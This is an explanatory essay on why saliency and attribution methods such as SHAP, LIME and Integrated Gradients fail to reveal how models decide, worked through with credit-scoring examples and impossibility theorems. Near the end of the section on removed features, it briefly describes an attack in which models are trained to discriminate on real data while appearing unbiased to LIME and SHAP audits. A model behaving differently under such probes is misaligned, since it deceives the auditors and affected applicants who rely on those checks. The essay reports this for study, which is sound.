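# Limits of saliency methods outside image recognition as evidence of how a model decides

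## Saliency maps and the question of how a model decides

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the input of a machine-learning model, with the strongest colours on the parts that most influenced the model's output. Those parts are pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, or time steps in a series of measurements. The colours show all the attribution scores for a single input. Each score is the number that a method gives to one input feature for its share in, or influence on, one output of the model. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* treats the pixel version as a special case of feature attribution, which also covers the columns of a table and the words of a text.

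The technique was developed for image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a neural network trained to name the object in a photograph and ranked the pixels by how much a small change in each would affect the score for one class of object. They expected the highest-ranked pixels to lie on the object. The method located objects reasonably well. Without training on object positions, it had an error rate of 46.4% in a public competition, against 29.9% for the winner, which had fuller supervision. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, describes a simpler experiment by Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a small grey square across an image and recorded how far the class score fell at each position. The score for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face.

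Saliency maps are popular because, as Bau explains, deep networks carry out long computations that are hard to follow, and a map replaces them with a direct link from input to output. This link is useful, but it leaves out the computation in between.

A trained model is a function f that returns an output y = f(x) for an input x. A neural network computes this function in layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation for language models that is simplified here. The computation starts from the input, a₀ = x. Each layer works on the values that the previous layer produced, aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), and the values of the last of n layers are the output, y = aₙ. The model's behaviour is the whole function f, which includes the outputs it would give for inputs that nobody has tried. Its decision process is the sequence of internal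 computations that turns an input into an output.

### Three questions about one refusal

Take a bank whose model estimates, from the entries in a loan application, how likely the applicant is to default. The bank refuses anyone whose score comes out too high. A refused applicant, or an auditor, might want to know three different things:

1. Influence: which entries affected this refusal?
2. Change: how would the output change if the entries changed?
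3. Process: by what steps did the model compute the output?

These are easy to confuse, but an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows the difference. An applicant has four marks against them: missed payments, many recent credit inquiries, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use). Missed payments raise the model's score by 3 points and inquiries raise it by 2.5, each independently. A short history and high utilisation together raise it by 4, but only when both are present. The applicant therefore scores 9.5 points above a profile that the bank would approve. That profile is the baseline, the reference input against which the method measures each feature's contribution.

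One common method of measuring influence switches the factors from the baseline's values to the applicant's in every possible order and averages the effect of each switch. It splits the joint 4 points evenly between history and utilisation, so the attribution scores are 3 for missed payments, 2.5 for inquiries, and 2 each for history and utilisation. A bank that gives two reasons for its refusal will therefore name missed payments and inquiries.

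The question of change has a different answer, because correcting the utilisation entry alone removes 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons in the letter would. If the cut-off is 6 points above the baseline, removing the missed payments would leave the applicant at 6.5 and still refused, while correcting the utilisation figure would bring them to 5.5 and get them the loan. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it. They also describe a case that counts against testing single changes. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so the test attributes nothing to either factor, even though together they account for the full penalty.

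Neither set of scores shows how the network computes its output. The network might have an internal unit that responds to the combination of short history and high utilisation, or it might sort applicants into rough types and add points for a type that resembles past defaulters. The scores would be the same in both cases if the outputs were the same for every input.

### What people take a heatmap to show

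*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats a heatmap as a claim that the model's decision depended more on some parts of the input than on the rest. US law requires roughly this kind of information from lenders. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to credit models, lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal but need not explain how or why those factors mattered. Many now pick the reasons with SHAP, a software library for the order-averaging method just described, or, for neural networks, with the related method Integrated Gradients. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that lenders must still give accurate reasons.

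Papers on saliency methods often present them as showing how a model decides, not just what it attends to. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) presents explanation methods of this kind as insight into "how models arrive at the denial or approval decisions". *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong, 2017) starts from the need to explain how algorithms arrived at their predictions, and in the next sentence offers methods that summarise where networks "look". *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the assumption linking the two as the "implicit promise" of attribution, that people who see what a model attends to will understand how it decides.

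Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a good example of saliency maps failing to show how a model decides. For one photograph of a dog, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Rudin argues that knowing where the network looks does not tell anyone what it does with that part of the image. Drawing on experiments with human users, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that attribution maps, however faithful, give people no useful information about the model when the important regions of different classes look sufficiently alike. The users needed to know what the model did with those regions, which the maps did not show.

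People do not reliably notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network on credit data, told nine interviewees that it scored requests for a higher card limit, and showed them three kinds of explanation of its outputs. The interviewees mostly read the explanations correctly, but when asked for something an explanation did not contain, they often made up an answer without realising it. Some saw a curve showing how the score changes with one feature and took its shape as evidence of how important that feature was. Giving people more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct this mistake. In a later test with 316 people, a chatbot that stated which conclusions the explanation could not support did help. Nine interviews is a small sample, and misreading the curve confuses change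 in the score with a feature's influence, which is a smaller mistake than confusing influence with the process by which a model decides. But people who make the smaller mistake without realising it would probably make the larger one too.

European law requires more explanation than the American notice gives. In 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. It may also be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. The ruling therefore covers all three questions. The court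 added that merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough, which is sensible because nobody could understand a large network's decision from a printout of every computation, even though the printout would contain the whole process.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

India's central bank also requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a bank with a complex model could put in the letter: the feature that an approximation of the model ranks highest, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence a loan officer writes afterwards. The loan officer's sentence may well be the most convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and they sharply distinguish this from faithfulness, which means that the explanation matches what the model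 does.

They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and perform better as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So neither users' approval nor their improved results are evidence of faithfulness.

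A second problem is that researchers use "faithful" in different senses. For Jacovi and Goldberg, a faithful explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, while for Shanklin and colleagues it accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. The bank's attribution scores could pass a test of faithfulness to behaviour without revealing the process. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful therefore needs to specify what it is faithful to. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 work, takes the view that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Engineers can record every internal value of a neural network, but the record does not identify which values led to the decision.

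Even a substitute model that closely matches the original's outputs can mislead about how the original decides. Rudin imagines a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but not race. Both are correlated with race in the American data, so a substitute that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and yield the explanation "because they are black". If only a person's race were changed, the substitute's prediction would change but the original's would not.

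That deliberate change is an intervention, which means altering an input, an environment or an internal value to see what follows. On the interventionist account of causation, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) draws on, a causal claim is a claim about what happens under interventions. Where the analyst intervenes determines what they can learn. Overwriting the utilisation entry gives evidence about the model's behaviour, while overwriting a value in a middle layer gives evidence about the process. An applicant who pays off a credit card intervenes in the world, and may change several entries at once. Joshi and colleagues insist on matching each claim to the evidence for it. A correlation between an internal value and refusals does not show that altering the value would change them. Even if altering it does change refusals on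 the cases tested, that does not show that it is *the* mechanism.

### From scores to behaviour, and from behaviour to process

An analyst has to make two inferences to get from a heatmap to a statement about how the bank's model decides. The first is from the scores ("missed payments 3, inquiries 2.5") to what the model would do with other applications. The second is from the model's outputs for all possible applications to the steps that produced them.

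Using a saliency map to learn how a model decides requires two inferences, from the scores to the model's behaviour and from that behaviour to the computation behind it, and either can fail without the other. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves, for a broad class of methods, that models can behave very differently around the same input and receive the same attribution. One model's output may rise with a feature while the other's falls, and an applicant cannot tell from the scores alone which model they are dealing with. Even if an analyst knew a model's complete behaviour, more than one computation could have produced it. Much of the research on explanations overlooks this. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on an unstated assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state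 the assumption explicitly but do not judge whether it is sound.

Safety researchers care about how a model decides because tests only sample its behaviour. A model may behave well in every test for reasons that hold only in the tests, and an assessor who sees just the test results cannot tell it from a sound model.

### Inputs other than images

A network's decision about a photograph is convenient to explain because the network receives all the pixels at once, processes them in a single pass, and does nothing that changes the image. Most of these conditions do not hold for other inputs.

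Suppose the bank's model reads two years of monthly card balances. January's balance affects February's, so it may affect the forecast only through February's, which is then a mediator. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that common attribution methods confuse this indirect effect with direct use of January's balance. It adds that an explanation can pass the usual test, in which changes to high-scoring inputs move the output more than changes to low-scoring ones, and still misrepresent the model's internal reasoning. The bank's records of how it handles each application, through checks, requests for documents and offers, are even harder for attribution methods. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) observes that consecutive steps in such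 records may depend strongly on each other or hardly at all, and that the records contain loops and branches, which methods built for ordinary time series ignore.

Some models also carry internal values, called a memory state, from one time step to the next. The same June balance can then lead to different outputs depending on what the model stored in May, and a heatmap over the June entries does not show the effect of those stored values.

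If a bank lets a model set each customer's credit limit every month, the model has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and its actions affect its later inputs. A higher limit in June lowers utilisation in July even if the customer spends exactly as before. Attribution scores for the July decision may point to the low utilisation as a reason, even though the model's own June decision produced it.

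Language models do something similar within a single answer. They produce text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If a model writes a short assessment before its recommendation, a saliency map for the final word "refuse" might highlight "missed payments" in that assessment most strongly. The map would not show why the model wrote "missed payments" in the first place.

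## How attribution scores are computed

The earlier case of a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad makes a good test for attribution methods, because it fits in one line:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

Each input is 1 if the factor is bad and 0 otherwise. The output is the penalty, which is the sum of the inputs, capped at 1. An applicant with both factors bad (1, 1) receives the full penalty of 1. The baseline is an applicant with neither (0, 0), who receives no penalty. Either bad factor alone would have produced the full penalty, so it is not obvious how much each one contributed. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small neural network with this behaviour to show that two popular kinds of method could miss both factors.

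### Small changes and single removals

Gradient saliency, the method behind the 2013 maps of Simonyan and colleagues, treats a network as if it were linear near the input. In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the weights show directly how strongly each feature counts. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but very close to any one input a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. The score φᵢ for feature i is

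φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input x

The analyst needs access to the network's internals, but the cost is only one run forwards and one backwards.

At (1, 1) the inputs add up to 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either leaves the output at 1 and both scores are 0. Gradients are misleadingly small wherever the output has levelled off. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 there. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input value, but the result is still 0 when the gradient is 0. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, which makes maps less speckled, but it gives the two inputs here nonzero scores only if the noise is large enough to bring their sum below the cap.

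Grad-CAM, a gradient method for image networks, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. This layer contains several maps Aᵏ, each of which records how strongly some visual feature is detected in each region of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map to get a weight αₖ, sums the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero, giving max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The resulting heatmap is blurry because it covers regions rather than pixels.

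Occlusion needs only the model's outputs. It replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the fall:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to its baseline value)

Correcting one bad factor again changes nothing, so both scores are 0. Every feature or patch needs its own run, and Bau says a single image takes hundreds. Zeiler and Fergus chose a grey square in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), but the colour, shape and size of the cover are all arbitrary. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35, as a compromise between sharp detail and a smooth appearance. These criteria concern how the map looks and have no bearing on whether it is faithful.

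### Dividing up the whole difference

The gradient and occlusion scores add up to 0, even though the applicant's penalty is 1 higher than the baseline's. A method is complete if this cannot happen, that is, if its scores always sum to the output minus the baseline output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here d is the number of features and x′ is the baseline. A second common requirement is linearity. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define it to mean that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores must be the same weighted sum of those models' scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves a theorem about methods that are both complete and linear, but it uses a different definition of linearity. Under that definition, if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature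 must get the score that its own function would give it.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, meets these requirements by looking at the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the input. The analyst moves from x′ to x in a straight line, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

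For the penalty, the line runs through the points (α, α). Each gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the cap takes effect, and 0 after that. Each averages 0.5 along the line, so each factor scores 0.5 and the two scores add up to the full penalty.

Usually 20 to 300 steps are enough to bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. This check catches arithmetic errors, but it cannot show that the total is divided correctly among the features. Sarpong and Commey explain that any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives the same total, while the individual scores depend on the path.

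Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because it uses only the gradients of the function, so its scores are the same whichever decision process produced the outputs, as in the loan example. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT does not meet it, because it passes the difference from the baseline back through the network layer by layer, in a single backward run, and the result can depend on how the network is built. Even so, DeepLIFT's scores do not describe the network's steps, since they are still one number per input feature. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network".

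The order-averaging method from the loan example computes Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S have their actual values. Then

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The second bracket is the effect of adding the feature to the set, and the first is the chance that exactly the members of S come before it in a random order. Whichever bad factor comes first adds the whole penalty of 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5 on average.

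Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can give different scores for the same input. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated Gradients, call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

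Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ combinations of d features, which is more than a million for 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which makes the calculation practical. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a linear model to the outputs, weighting the combinations so that a fit to all of them would give the exact Shapley values. A later version, TreeSHAP, quickly computes exact values for models made of decision trees, which are common in lending.

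### A linear fit near one input

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also fits a linear model to a complex one, but gives more weight to inputs close to the one under explanation. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Create thousands of variants by removing random parts (for images, greying them out), and run the model on each.
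3. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, π(z).
4. Find the linear model g that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², usually with a limit on the number of parts it may use. Its coefficients are the scores.

Computing the scores with 5,000 variants took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds for a model of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for an image network on the hardware of the time.

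The result depends on the weights. Suppose the applicant's actual input (1, 1) has weight 1, the variants (1, 0) and (0, 1) have weight 0.5 each, and (0, 0) has weight 0.1. The best linear fit, with a free constant, gives each factor a score of 0.2. If all four inputs have equal weight, each factor scores 0.5, and if (0, 0) has almost no weight, both scores are close to 0. The result also depends on the choice of parts. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain that label.

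### Attention weights

Language models contain numbers that look like ready-made attribution scores. In a transformer, the type of network behind them, each layer updates its values for one word by mixing in values from other words. The attention weight

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

is the share of word j in the mix for word i, where sᵢⱼ measures how well the two match. Reading off these weights costs nothing beyond the ordinary run. But they are never negative, so they cannot mark a word as evidence against an output, and they do not add up to any difference in output. Information also takes other routes through a network. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection about an older type of language network, in which a word could also affect the output through the memory state. A refinement called attention rollout combines the weights of all layers by averaging each layer's table of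 weights with an identity matrix, which stands for the information a word keeps, and multiplying the results. Researchers still dispute how far attention explains an output.

### One model, several questions

The methods disagree about the penalty because their scores measure different things:

| Method | Scores for x₁ and x₂ | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | Effect of a very small change in one factor |
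| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | Effect of removing one factor while the other stays |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | Share of the rise as both factors grow together from the baseline |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | Effect of adding the factor, averaged over both orders |
| LIME | From 0 to 0.5 each | Slope of the best linear fit, which depends on the weights |

An applicant who wants to know whether correcting one entry would help can use the occlusion scores of 0, while a bank that has to account for the whole penalty needs the scores of 0.5. But the scores of 0.5 do not show that either factor alone would have been enough to cause the penalty. Sarpong and Commey work through the model x₁x₂, in which the penalty applies only if both factors are bad, and at (1, 1) Integrated Gradients and Shapley values again give each factor 0.5. Occlusion distinguishes the two models, because removing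 either factor from x₁x₂ removes the whole penalty and each factor therefore scores 1. Those scores add up to 2, twice the penalty.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the original papers are about a decade old, but their methods are still the usual choice. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists SHAP and LIME first among common explanation methods. The best counts of use come from medicine, where *Explainable AI in healthcare* found SHAP in about 21 of 36 studies, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. SHAP is the most common method for tabular data. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method used SHAP. Grad-CAM and related methods are the most common in imaging, where *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found them in 21 of 32 studies. There are exceptions, such as palliative care, where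 *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* counted 45 studies with feature-importance rankings and only 9 with SHAP.

An attribution method's wide use is weak evidence of its quality. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* says healthcare researchers repeatedly choose SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM because they are popular, not because of systematic comparison. Large language models have no standard method. Sarpong and Commey treat attribution for these models as largely an open problem, because the same prompt can produce different answers, computing gradients takes a lot of processing in very large models, and it is unclear whether to score words, passages or documents.

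### The choice of baseline

Software makes it easy to run these methods without thinking about their settings. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares methods at their libraries' default settings and uses a baseline of all zeros for Integrated Gradients. In a loan application, that baseline could mean an applicant with no income and an age of zero, unless the bank has rescaled its data so that zero stands for the average.

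Changing the baseline can change the scores even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the comparison applicant already has the first bad factor, the baseline is (1, 0) and its penalty is already 1. This leaves no difference to divide, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give 0 and 0. For x₁x₂, the same switch changes the scores from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey report that on real models, switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most features' scores.

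Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image. Sarpong and Commey reply that black is almost always wrong for images, because black pixels are themselves features. The Integrated Gradients formula supports their objection. It multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, even if the network recognises the object by its dark colour. For text, the usual baseline of all zeros does not correspond to any word.

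No baseline is correct for every purpose. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the analyst ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they averaged over shuffled versions of each sequence. A refused applicant might reasonably want a comparison with a typical approved applicant. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if the analyst does not state the baseline or presents the scores as the only possible ones. This is fair, and it means a heatmap without a stated baseline is incomplete.

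### Removed features and unfamiliar inputs

A model needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing it. The replacement often creates an off-distribution input, one unlike those the model was trained on or meets in use. If a method changes an applicant's age to 20 but keeps their 30-year credit history, the model scores a person who cannot exist. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP all create such combinations, and the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows passes through half-faded images.

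A model's outputs for inputs that never occur can determine the attribution scores. Suppose the two bad factors always occur together, so the bank's records contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). The models min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and x₁x₂ then agree on every real applicant. But for an applicant with both factors, occlusion gives scores of 0 and 0 for the first model and 1 and 1 for the second. The scores differ only because the models give different outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur.

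The problem for SHAP is how to define v(S). Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over cases that share the known feature values, which keeps the combinations realistic. Because this average is hard to estimate, they then assume that the features are independent, which lets in impossible applicants. The realistic version, however, can credit a feature the model ignores. If two columns always hold the same figure and the model reads only the first, knowing the second is as good as knowing the first, so each column receives half the credit. The scores then reflect the data as well as the model. Some methods use a second, generative model to fill in plausible values, but then someone has to check that model too.

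A developer can also exploit unfamiliar inputs deliberately. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues trained models that discriminate on real data but appear unbiased under LIME and Kernel SHAP. The attack works because the inputs those methods create look different from real ones, so a model can behave differently on them than it does on real applicants.

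## What an attribution score implies about the model's behaviour

An applicant who learns that missed payments had an attribution score of 3 will probably conclude that fewer missed payments would have lowered the risk estimate. This conclusion extends a score for one application to other, similar applications. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove that such conclusions can be no more reliable than guesses for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method that is both complete and linear.

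Attribution scores might be used for recourse or to find spurious features. In recourse, a person wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower their predicted chance of default, so they need to know which way the output moves when the feature changes. A developer looking for spurious features wants to know whether an image classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark, so they need to know whether changing that feature moves the output at all.

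### Four models with one feature

Suppose a model has a single feature t, the baseline is 0 and the example is x = 1. Every complete method must give t the score f(1) − f(0), because none of the difference can be assigned to another feature. Each model below is either one straight line or two that meet at t = 0.5, and continues with the same slope beyond t = 1.

| Model | Output at t = 0, 0.5 and 1 | Score | Change in output per unit of t near x = 1 |
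|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | +1 |
| High peak | 0, 2, 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Low peak | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Plateau | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ramp is f(t) = t. The high peak rises from 0 to 2 at t = 0.5, then falls to 1 at the example, where t = 1. Integrated Gradients averages the high peak's slopes, 4 over the first half and −2 over the second, and gives a score of 1, the same as for the ramp. But lowering t slightly from the example would reduce the ramp's output and increase the high peak's, so an applicant who acted on the score could make their result worse.

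A score of 0 is no more reliable. The low peak scores 0 although its output near the example is twice as sensitive to t as the ramp's, while the plateau scores 1 and does not respond to small changes. The behaviour near the example does not determine the score either. The two peaks respond identically to every small change around x = 1, yet one scores 1 and the other 0.

### The general result

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the analyst's task as a hypothesis test. The analyst picks a feature and a window around its current value, then decides between two descriptions of the model inside that window, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The analyst sees only the attribution scores and follows a fixed rule, such as answering "rises" whenever the feature's score is positive. The rule may also involve chance.

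Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability that it answers "rises" when the output does rise, and specificity is the probability that it does not answer "rises" when the output falls. A perfect rule has 1 for both. A biased coin that comes up "rises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, so its two numbers always add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

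specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here both numbers are guarantees, meaning the rates for whichever models the rule handles worst.

The ramp and the high peak are enough to prove this for one feature. Both have a score of 1, so the rule must treat them alike. If it outputs "rises" with probability p when the score is 1, it is correct for the ramp with probability p and for the high peak with probability 1 − p. Its guaranteed sensitivity is therefore at most p, and its guaranteed specificity is at most 1 − p.

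The proof for many features uses two properties of the method, linearity and completeness. In a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, linearity means that each feature's score depends only on its own function. Completeness then fixes the score as that function's value at the example minus its average value at the baseline. Someone trying to make the rule fail can therefore give the function any shape inside the window, then adjust it outside the window to produce any chosen score. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that for every model the rule gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong.

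This construction needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must cover values outside the window where the function can bend. In the one-feature example, the window runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so the function can bend between 0 and 0.5. Second, the class of possible models must include functions made of straight pieces. This is true of ordinary neural networks with ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

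The result applies only to features that can vary continuously, so it does not directly cover yes-or-no entries or the choice of a word. For SHAP, it covers only the usual version, which fills in missing features as if they were independent. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* has separate proofs for time series.

### Do trained networks behave this badly?

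A guarantee concerns the worst case, which a bank's network might never resemble, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on real data. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for features, and compared the scores with how the networks behaved. Their examples include the recourse task on a wine-quality dataset and the spurious-features task on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In each case they plotted sensitivity against specificity for rules based on the scores.

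The points lay close to the diagonal line that guessing would produce. On some datasets the rules were right more than half the time only because one answer was much more common than the other, and guessing did as well. For example, if 80% of the cases are "rises", always answering "rises" is right 80% of the time.

These experiments give much more reason to think the theorem matters beyond contrived functions. They do not show how often scores mislead in general. The results are also presented as curves without a summary number, so it is hard to say exactly how close the scores came to guessing.

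*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features extracted from inside a language model and compared the scores with the effects of changing those features directly. Most of the apparent links between the two disappeared after statistical correction. Scores for individual inputs kept some information about the direction of the effect, but averaging over inputs destroyed it. Agreement between SHAP and other attribution methods did not indicate that either was right about the effects, so a bank could not check its SHAP scores by also running Integrated Gradients.

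### When a score does restrict the model

Attribution scores are reliable for linear models, where each score is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline, so anyone who knows the distance can work out the weight. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show how far this extends to models that are only nearly linear. They consider methods that are linear, are complete for a fixed baseline, and give 0 to any feature that never affects the output. With inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such a method must give

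φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ (x₀) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + remainder

where x₀ is any point in the input space. If the method's scores also change smoothly when the model does, the remainders for all features together are at most L × d × M / 2. Here M is the model's greatest curvature, d is the number of features, and L measures how strongly the scores react to a change in the model. A linear model has no curvature, so the remainder vanishes. The bound grows with the number of features, however, and for a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels it is useful only if the model is almost perfectly straight.

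The theorem also does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. If the window is small enough, the gradient at the example correctly shows whether the output rises or falls. It is 1 for the ramp and −2 for the high peak. But an applicant needs to know about changes of a realistic size, and the gradient may differ a short distance away.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider someone who knows only that a model belongs to some class, such as decision trees, and has seen its output for one applicant. They call an explanation informative if it lets this person rule out some pattern of outputs, for a random sample of other applicants, that they could not rule out before. They describe this as a minimum requirement, which does not by itself make an explanation useful.

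An applicant's SHAP values do not restrict what a decision tree of unlimited depth outputs for the other applicants in the sample. They depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put every other applicant into a tiny compartment of its own that contains no such case, and give each of them any output without changing the SHAP values. The same is true of models that add up one deep tree per feature. For additive models like these, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, but only at the applicant's own value, which does not restrict the contribution at any other value.

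SHAP values become informative once the depth of the tree has a known limit. A tree of depth K can give at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so a large enough sample uses them all up and leaves none for behaviour that the SHAP values don't reflect. But the proof needs a sample of about 2ᴷ applicants, which is over a billion for a depth of 30. For gradients, the corresponding condition is a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

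In the one-feature example, an analyst who knows that the output never changes faster than the feature can conclude from a score of 1 that the output follows the ramp between t = 0 and t = 1. Without that knowledge, the same score is also compatible with many different peaks and dips. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes attribution scores report the assumptions behind the method, and they offer a ten-item checklist for this. The results of Günther and colleagues imply that the report should also state how simple the model is known to be.

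They also prove that if one gradient or SHAP explanation is uninformative for a class of models, so is any finite number of them. Their standard is strict because it treats every function in the class as a real possibility, including many that training would probably never produce. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable without ruling them out, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs in code.

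### Averages over many cases

Researchers often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard features with low averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model for which this method would discard a feature that matters. The data lie on a ring, and the feature's SHAP value is exactly 0 at every point on the ring even though the output clearly depends on it. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of feature values that lie off the ring, where the model's outputs can cancel the feature's effect.

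If the analyst first shuffles each column independently, so that the scored cases include the unrealistic combinations, a low average score does imply that removing the feature would have little effect on the outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this also holds for Kernel SHAP, whether or not it approximates the true Shapley values accurately. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns a single example and its surroundings. But this conclusion is narrower than most users want. It can justify dropping a feature, but it does not show what would happen to an individual applicant if their own figures changed.

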